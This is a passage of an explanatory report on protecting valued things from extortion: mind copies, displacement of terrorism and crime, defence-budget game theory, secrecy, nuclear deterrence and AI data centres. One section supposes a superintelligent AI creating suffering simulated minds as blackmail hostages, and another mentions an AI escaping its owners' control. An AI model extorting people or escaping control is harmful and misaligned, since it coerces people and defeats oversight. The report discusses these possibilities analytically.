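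Other philosophers think that a person is a living animal, or that a person survives only if their brain does, and on either view the traveller's death is an ordinary death. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation. About 54 per cent said the person would die, and 27 per cent said they would survive.

A defender who gave a copy a 30 per cent chance of preserving everything that matters could set *r* at 0.3, which would reduce the exposure in the earlier example from 63 to 44. A defender who fully accepted Parfit's view could set *r* much higher if the copy was recent, since a copy made a year ago would lack a year of memories. But a copy is no use against torture on any view of survival, because the original still feels the pain.

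Copies of minds would also be new people to threaten. As with company data, each extra copy would be one more that a thief could steal, but unlike a database, a stolen mind might suffer if running it produced experience. The thief could run it in secret, restart it from the same moment a thousand times, or force it to work. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a speculative study of a society of copied minds, the economist Robin Hanson expected such theft to be one of that society's main fears.

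Paying the thief would work as poorly as paying for silence about stolen files. Encryption would protect a stored copy but not a running one, because a computer would have to decrypt a mind to run it. So someone who wanted a backup but feared theft would do best to leave it switched off.

### Newly created minds as hostages

Every protection so far assumes that the hostage exists before the threat, but an AI might be able to create its own hostages. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI might do to conscious minds inside its own computations, for example by simulating people in enough detail that they could suffer. One motive he considered was blackmail, since a superintelligent machine could threaten to mistreat sentient simulations to influence someone outside who cared about them.

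No shelter can protect such hostages, because the threatener makes them on its own hardware. An attack on them is certain to succeed, so *s* is 1. Later kindness would not undo their suffering, so *r* is 0. The number of hostages depends on the threatener's computing power, and the defender cannot reduce that number by moving or dispersing anything. Suppose a threatener can run a million minds, and the defender counts the torment of each as a loss of 0.001 units. If *w* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.1, the exposure is 700, compared with 63 for the unprotected good in the original example. A defender who thought there was only a 10 per cent chance the minds could suffer would still have an exposure of 70.

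Nobody has made a threat of this kind with digital minds, and nobody knows whether a computer program can suffer. But people have threatened animals to extort money. In 2005, the owner of a rabbit named Toby said on a website that he would eat it unless strangers sent him $50,000. The threat may have been a joke, but he needed only a pet and an audience that cared about rabbits to make it.

A threatener would have to persuade the defender that the simulated minds existed and could suffer, which might be very hard. A recording of a simulated person begging for help is easy to fake, and an honest demonstration would require the threatener to reveal how its program worked. The defender might also suspect that the minds would suffer whatever it conceded. These doubts reduce exposure to extortion but don't protect the minds, if they exist. The only physical way to protect them is to prevent the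 threatener from getting enough computing power to run them.

This kind of threat works only on a defender who cares about suffering wherever it occurs. A threatener could create more hostages against a defender whose compassion extends to more beings. A government that cared only about its own citizens could ignore the threat, as could anyone who was sure that machines cannot feel.

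## How adversaries respond to protection

Adversaries may respond to protection by switching to a new target or method, which is called displacement. An AI that created its own hostages would be an extreme case. Most real cases are simpler. Before Mark Domingo plotted to bomb a neo-Nazi rally in California in 2019, he considered attacking a Jewish place of worship. He told an undercover FBI agent that the businesses and security cameras in the area had put him off. *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* (Marchment, Clemmow and Gill, 2025) describes the case and lists five forms of displacement: attackers can change the place, time, target or tactic, or new attackers can take up the opportunity.

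### Evidence from terrorism

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in the early 1970s, after a wave of hijackings. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) measured the effect using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Its model related each type of attack to earlier attacks of every type, so it could detect a rise in one type after a policy had suppressed another. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, sieges and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations.

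Terrorists who switch from hijacking to kidnapping still have hostages to trade, but those who switch from besieging embassies to shooting ambassadors in the street have nothing to bargain with. Fortifying embassies therefore probably gave terrorists fewer chances to extort governments without making diplomats much safer. *Game Theorist Describes Unintended Consequences of U.S. Counterterrorism Policies*, a US National Science Foundation article about a lecture Sandler gave there, reports his conclusion that the shift from attacking buildings to attacking people caused greater human harm.

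A 2006 review of five studies found that stricter airport security led to about six fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, according to a summary on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods. The total number of attacks did not change significantly. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they largely examined the same events. The totals also count the hijacking of a full airliner and the kidnapping of one businessman as one event each. If an average hijacking trapped 80 people and an average attack of another kind harmed five, the change would have spared about 500 people and harmed 34. However, this comparison counts a hijacked passenger the same as an assassination victim, although most hijacked passengers survived.

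Henda Hsu and Robert Apel, also studying metal detectors, argued in 2015 that displacement is not inevitable and that benefits can spread to unprotected targets, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This can happen when attackers overestimate how far the new protection extends, or decide that attacks in general are no longer worth the effort.

Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad. Using data from 1994 to 2013, they found that attacks fell in both places. They suggest that few anti-American groups can operate far from home, and that most are occupied with local conflicts and mainly attack non-Americans. This is good evidence against one form of displacement, but the United States also went to war and greatly expanded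 its intelligence work in those years. A count of attacks on American targets would miss any shift towards victims from other countries.

*Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits into Evaluations of Counterterrorism* likewise found no displacement after government action against animal-rights and environmental extremists, and some diffusion of benefits. But that study concerned government efforts such as laws, which, unlike a fence, still apply when an offender switches targets. Marchment and colleagues think protecting officials and soldiers has pushed terrorists towards schools, transport hubs and places of worship. When they wrote, nobody had systematically reviewed how well physical protection prevents terrorism at such sites.

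### Evidence from ordinary crime

Criminologists have looked for displacement much more often in burglary, robbery and theft. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and surveillance. Researchers had checked for displacement or diffusion 572 times in those evaluations. The table's figures come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

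| What changed | Times researchers checked | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

These percentages show how often researchers found an effect, not how much crime moved. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to another place, on average, than was prevented. Researchers may have missed some displacement because offenders moved to another police district or to crimes that people seldom report.

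Extortionists probably adapt more than these averages suggest. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for new targets than opportunists are. Offenders also prefer targets and methods they already know. A ransomware group can use the same tools against thousands of companies, so it loses little when one company defends itself well. Somali pirates who fail to reach a crew can look for another ship in the same waters. But an extortionist who wants a concession from one particular government cannot get it by attacking an unrelated target, and has to find something else the government values to threaten.

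A fence that only diverts a thief to the house next door helps its owner but not the neighbourhood. Owners who think only of themselves may then spend too much on visible protection, each trying to be slightly harder to attack than the others. Hidden protection can benefit other owners too, which leads people to buy too little of it. In a 1998 paper, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a concealed radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities where it was common, without an appreciable rise in other crimes. Owners who bought the device received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so too few people bought it.

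### Dividing a defence budget

A defender with several sites has to expect that protecting one will shift attacks to others. The political scientist Robert Powell modeled this problem in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007). In his basic model, the defender divides a budget among the sites, and the attacker sees the result and strikes wherever it expects to gain most. The defender should therefore divide the budget so that the attacker's best option is as poor as possible.

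For example, a defender might have one unit of budget to spend on protecting three sites worth 100, 60 and 20. The chance that an attack destroys a site falls steadily from 1 when nothing is spent on it to 0 when the whole unit is.

| Division of the budget | Expected loss, first site | Second site | Third site | Attacker's best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the first | 0 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
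| One-third each | 66.7 | 40 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| In proportion to value | 44.4 | 40 | 17.8 | 44.4 |
| 0.625, 0.375 and nothing | 37.5 | 37.5 | 20 | 37.5 |

To divide the budget best, the defender starts with the most valuable site. Spending 0.4 there lowers its expected loss to 60, the same as the second site's. The defender then splits the remaining 0.6 between these two sites so that their expected losses stay equal, reaching 37.5 when the budget runs out. The third site gets nothing because the attacker would gain only 20 there even if it were unguarded. It would be worth protecting only if the budget exceeded about 1.47 units.

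This division also gives the lowest exposure to a threat against any one site. With the values of *w* and *b* used earlier, the largest concession a threatener could extract with such a threat is 70 without protection, 42 if the defender guards only the first site, and about 26 with the best division. Completely protecting the first site would not reduce exposure to zero, because the threatener would threaten the second.

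If an attacker can strike all three sites at once, spending everything on the first site is better, because it leaves a total expected loss of 80, compared with 95 for the division that works best against a single attack. It is also better against accidental fires that are equally likely at each site, since these are not aimed at the weakest one. A defender therefore has to judge both how many attacks an enemy can carry out and how much of the danger comes from enemies rather than accidents.

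Real protection usually has diminishing returns, since the first guard on an empty site helps more than the tenth. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, build this into a model of two sites. The first is worth 1 and the second *A*, and spending *x* on either reduces the chance of a successful attack to e^−x. If the budget *R* is large enough to protect both, the best amount to spend on the first is

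r = (R − ln A) / 2

With a budget of 10 and a second site worth twice as much as the first, the formula gives 4.65 to the first and 5.35 to the second. The more valuable site thus gets only about 15 per cent more protection. The paper also examines defenders who make mistakes in dividing the budget. The more erratic their choices, the more they lose.

An attacker may value the sites differently from the defender. Powell (2009) shows in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* that the defender should still minimize the attacker's best payoff rather than the defender's largest loss. Suppose a government values a museum at 100 and a barracks at 60, but an enemy would gain 30 from destroying the museum and 60 from destroying the barracks. The government should spend a third of its one unit of protection on the museum and two-thirds on the barracks, which limits the enemy's gain to 20 at either site.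 An extortionist usually cares about a target only because of what its owner would pay, so in that case the owner's values are a better guide.

### When attackers try harder

Attackers can also stay with the same target and use more force. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) modelled an attacker who chooses how much effort to put into an attack. They found that stronger defences can lead the attacker to put in more effort to make up for a lower chance of success, or less effort because attacking has become less profitable.

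Both responses occur in a simple example where the attacker's chance of success is its effort divided by the combined effort of both sides. Success is worth 100 to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs 1.

| Defender's effort | Attacker's best effort | Chance of success | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

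Attacks in the second row are more violent than those in the first, although they succeed less often. This could be a poor result for a crew whose door is strong enough to make pirates bring cutting equipment but too weak to keep them out. More protection reduces violence only at higher levels.

Unlike terrorists, storms do not adapt to defences. A government that expects terrorists to offset much of its spending against them may therefore do better to spend some of the money on flood barriers. Measures that help against both attacks and accidents, such as an off-site copy of a database, still protect against fire and disk failure even if every extortionist finds a way round them.

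### What to reveal and what to hide

A backup that nobody knows about still saves its owner's data, but it cannot discourage an extortionist from attacking. An owner who wants to prevent the threat has to let people know that the protection exists. The owner can do this without revealing where the backup is, which matters because ransomware attackers usually try to delete any backup they can find.

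The three-site example shows how much difference this can make if one guard, who completely protects whichever site he is at, replaces the budget. He spends a random 62.5 per cent of days at the first site and the rest at the second. An attacker who knows these odds but not today's roster can expect to gain 37.5. One who sees the roster can expect to gain 75 on average, because he can always attack the more valuable of the two unguarded sites, which is worth 60 when the guard is at the first site and 100 when he is at the second.

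Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to randomize their road checkpoints and dog patrols, and US air marshals have used a similar one to choose flights. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) proved that in a large class of cases, including the airport, a schedule designed for an attacker who knows the odds is also right for one who knows nothing. The police therefore don't need to find out how closely anyone is watching them. The proof requires that guards who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. The result often fails when an attacker can hit several targets at once.

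Guarding a weak site can reveal that it is weak. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who knows which sites are weak and an attacker who does not. For example, an owner might have two equally valuable warehouses that look identical from outside. An attack would succeed 80 per cent of the time at one and 40 per cent at the other, and she can afford to reduce those chances by 20 percentage points in total. If she spends everything on the weaker warehouse, the attacker sees the extra guards, guesses that it is weaker and attacks it, with a 60 per cent chance of success. If she divides the money equally, the attacker has to choose at random, and the average chance of success is 50 per cent.

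The advice changes if the weak site is much easier to improve. Suppose the same money could cut the risk by 50 percentage points at the weak warehouse or by 20 at the other. Spending it all on the weak warehouse would leave an attack with a 30 per cent chance of success there and 40 per cent at the other. The attacker would choose the other warehouse and succeed 40 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 per cent if the owner divided the money. Powell found that secrecy generally matters more when weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, but that fixing the weakness may matter more when weak sites are easier to improve.

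Spending can also reveal what an owner values. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) models a contest in which only the defender knows which of several assets is the valuable one. The attacker watches where the defender sends resources to infer which asset it is, and must reach it before time runs out. Guarding the valuable asset from the beginning reveals it, so the defender may gain by sending some guards elsewhere. Similarly, a family that puts a new safe in only one room reveals where its valuables are.

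Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, compare telling the truth about a defence, saying nothing and lying. Earlier work by Zhuang and Bier had suggested that if the attacker already knows the defender's values and costs, telling the truth is at least as good as secrecy or lying, because a defender who shows a strong position can steer the attacker away from it. Secrecy or lying can do better when the attacker doesn't know those values and costs, since a vulnerable defender can then imitate a stronger one. *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System* adds that a government may lose part of the advantage of showing its defences first if it does not know what the attacker wants.

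A bluff becomes less convincing as attackers test it. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a site is well defended, and that an attack would succeed 20 per cent of the time if it is and 80 per cent if it isn't. One successful attack lowers that 50 per cent to 20, and a second lowers it to about 6. In one version of the model by Zhuang and colleagues, the attacker learns each period's real defences before the next begins, so deception can work only once. A bluff such as a fake camera may therefore deter a passing thief, but not a group that probes a network every week.

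### Mutual vulnerability

So far, this report has considered only how protection affects the side that makes threats. Between two armed states, each side both makes threats and defends against them, so a shelter in one country can alarm the other.

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the nuclear balance was a modern version of the old practice of rulers exchanging hostages to keep the peace. Each superpower could destroy the other's cities even after being attacked, so neither had much to gain by attacking. He concluded that the most urgent task was to protect retaliatory weapons rather than people. A government whose missiles can survive a surprise attack has time to find out whether a warning is false. But if one side could protect its cities, it would have less to fear from starting a war, and the other might strike before the protection was ready.

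A limited missile defence shows the problem most clearly, because it helps a country far more when it attacks first than when it is attacked. In a simple case, two countries have 100 missiles each, and one builds a defence that can stop ten. If its rival attacks first, 90 missiles still get through. If the country with the defence attacks first and destroys 90 of its rival's missiles, it can stop all ten that are left to retaliate.

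Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary until 1968, also expected the Soviet Union to respond to an American defence by building more missiles, which would cost less than the interceptors. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at first rejected the idea that defences were a danger. But in May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two local sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, while the United States shut down its North Dakota site in 1976, within months of completing it.

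The treaty did not restrict civil defence, but critics made a similar case against large shelter programmes. Leaders who believed most of their people would survive might take more risks, and an enemy could cancel the benefit by adding warheads. Evacuating cities during a crisis would be even more dangerous, because it could look like the last step before an attack.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, gave the main reply in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He argued that a country certain to lose nearly everyone in a nuclear war cannot convincingly refuse a demand backed by a nuclear threat, or promise to fight for its allies. When hardening lowers *s* from 0.9 to 0.3 in the exposure model, the defender's expected loss from refusing falls from 72 to 24. A threatener who sees this has more reason to expect refusal and less reason to make the demand.

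Kahn and the treaty's supporters described the same effect. Protection makes a government less afraid of a fight, which helps it both resist other countries' demands and make its own. A rival usually can't tell which the government intends, and later governments may have different plans.

The argument remains unsettled because there was no nuclear war before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, while it was in force, or after the United States withdrew in 2002. There is better evidence that states respond to defences by switching methods. The United States put several warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented weapons designed to evade American interceptors, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and linked them to the American withdrawal. Russia might have developed some of them anyway, but it clearly did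 not accept that defences had weakened its threat.

### Hostages that support a bargain

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in a 1983 article, *Credible Commitments*, that hostages can also help honest people trade. A supplier may have to buy a special machine to serve one customer. If the machine costs $100,000 and would fetch only $30,000 elsewhere, a cancelled order would leave the supplier $70,000 worse off. The supplier may therefore refuse the work, even though both would profit from it. The customer can overcome this by putting down a $70,000 deposit, to be forfeited if they cancel. The customer offers this hostage willingly because it makes their promise believable.

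Such a hostage has to be vulnerable. If the customer could secretly recover the deposit, or had insurance against losing it, the supplier would be no safer than before. The hostage should also be of little use to the person who holds it, who might otherwise invent an excuse to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the less beautiful one, because his rival will be less tempted to keep her. Money is useful to whoever holds it, so a customer may prefer to leave the deposit with a neutral third party.

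Even a precious hostage may not secure a promise. Francis I of France won his freedom from the emperor Charles V in 1526 by promising to give up Burgundy and handing over his two eldest sons. Once free, he rejected the treaty, and Charles held the boys for about four years, until France paid a huge ransom. Charles did not get Burgundy. The children suffered for a bargain they had no part in, which is a strong reason not to use people as security when a deposit would do.

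### Data centres as hostages

Some writers on AI policy want a form of mutual vulnerability between states racing to build more capable AI. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state aggressively tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to discourage the attempt.

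The deterrence plan proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang works only if data centres remain vulnerable. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Their plan reverses Schelling's version of nuclear deterrence, which protected the weapons and left the population exposed.

The objections to leaving data centres unprotected resemble those in the missile debate. A government that cannot protect its data centres is open to extortion by anyone able to destroy them, including rivals who want something unrelated to AI. It also has to trust its rivals to recognize a dangerous project and ignore an ordinary one, which is harder than counting missile silos because satellite images cannot show what a model is being trained to do. Copying a trained model to a second site is far easier than rebuilding a data centre, so an attack made after the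 model was copied might destroy the hardware but not the model.

Protecting data centres could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Suppose a rival believes that a project has a 50 per cent chance of giving its owner dominance, which would do the rival 100 units of harm, and that retaliation for sabotage would do 20 units. If sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of success, it prevents an expected loss of 45 and is worth attempting. Moving the computers underground might reduce that chance to 30 per cent, and sabotage would then prevent an expected loss of only 15. The rival therefore has a strong reason to act before the builders finish. Hardening would also make the building more difficult for its owners to destroy, which they might need to do if an AI running there escaped their control.

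### When protection calms and when it provokes

Protection is unlikely to provoke anyone if its owner cannot use it to attack. Good backups do not help a hospital threaten a ransomware group, and a seed vault gives a country no advantage in a war. Pirates may become more violent when a crew locks itself in, but they have no reason to fear that the crew will attack them.

Armed rivals have more reason to worry. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that one state's attempts to become safer often make others less safe. The danger is smallest when defence is easier than attack and the two look different. A buried missile that can survive a first strike but could not destroy the enemy's missiles meets both conditions fairly well. An interceptor in a country with a large first-strike force does not, for the reason given earlier in the case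 of the ten interceptors. Shelters fall in between, and how alarming they are depends largely on what weapons the country building them has.

How quickly protection is built also affects how adversaries respond. Finland and Switzerland built their shelters over decades, and neither has nuclear weapons, so Moscow can infer very little about Finland's intentions from a new shelter in Helsinki. Rapid building during a crisis gives a rival a reason to act before the work is finished. Likewise, an extortionist who learns that a backup will be ready next month has a reason to strike this week. ICARDA, the gene bank near Aleppo, avoided this danger by telling the press about its duplicate seeds only after the last shipment had left Syria.

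A defender should check whether anyone relies on the good's vulnerability as a guarantee. If two states refrain from attacking because each could hurt the other, neither can remove its own vulnerability and expect the other to behave as before. They could add protection in small, matching steps, with inspections to show that neither is preparing to strike. Similarly, a customer who wants his deposit back can first offer the supplier a different security. Defenders don't owe this care to kidnappers or ransomware groups, because the victims never agreed to give them a guarantee.
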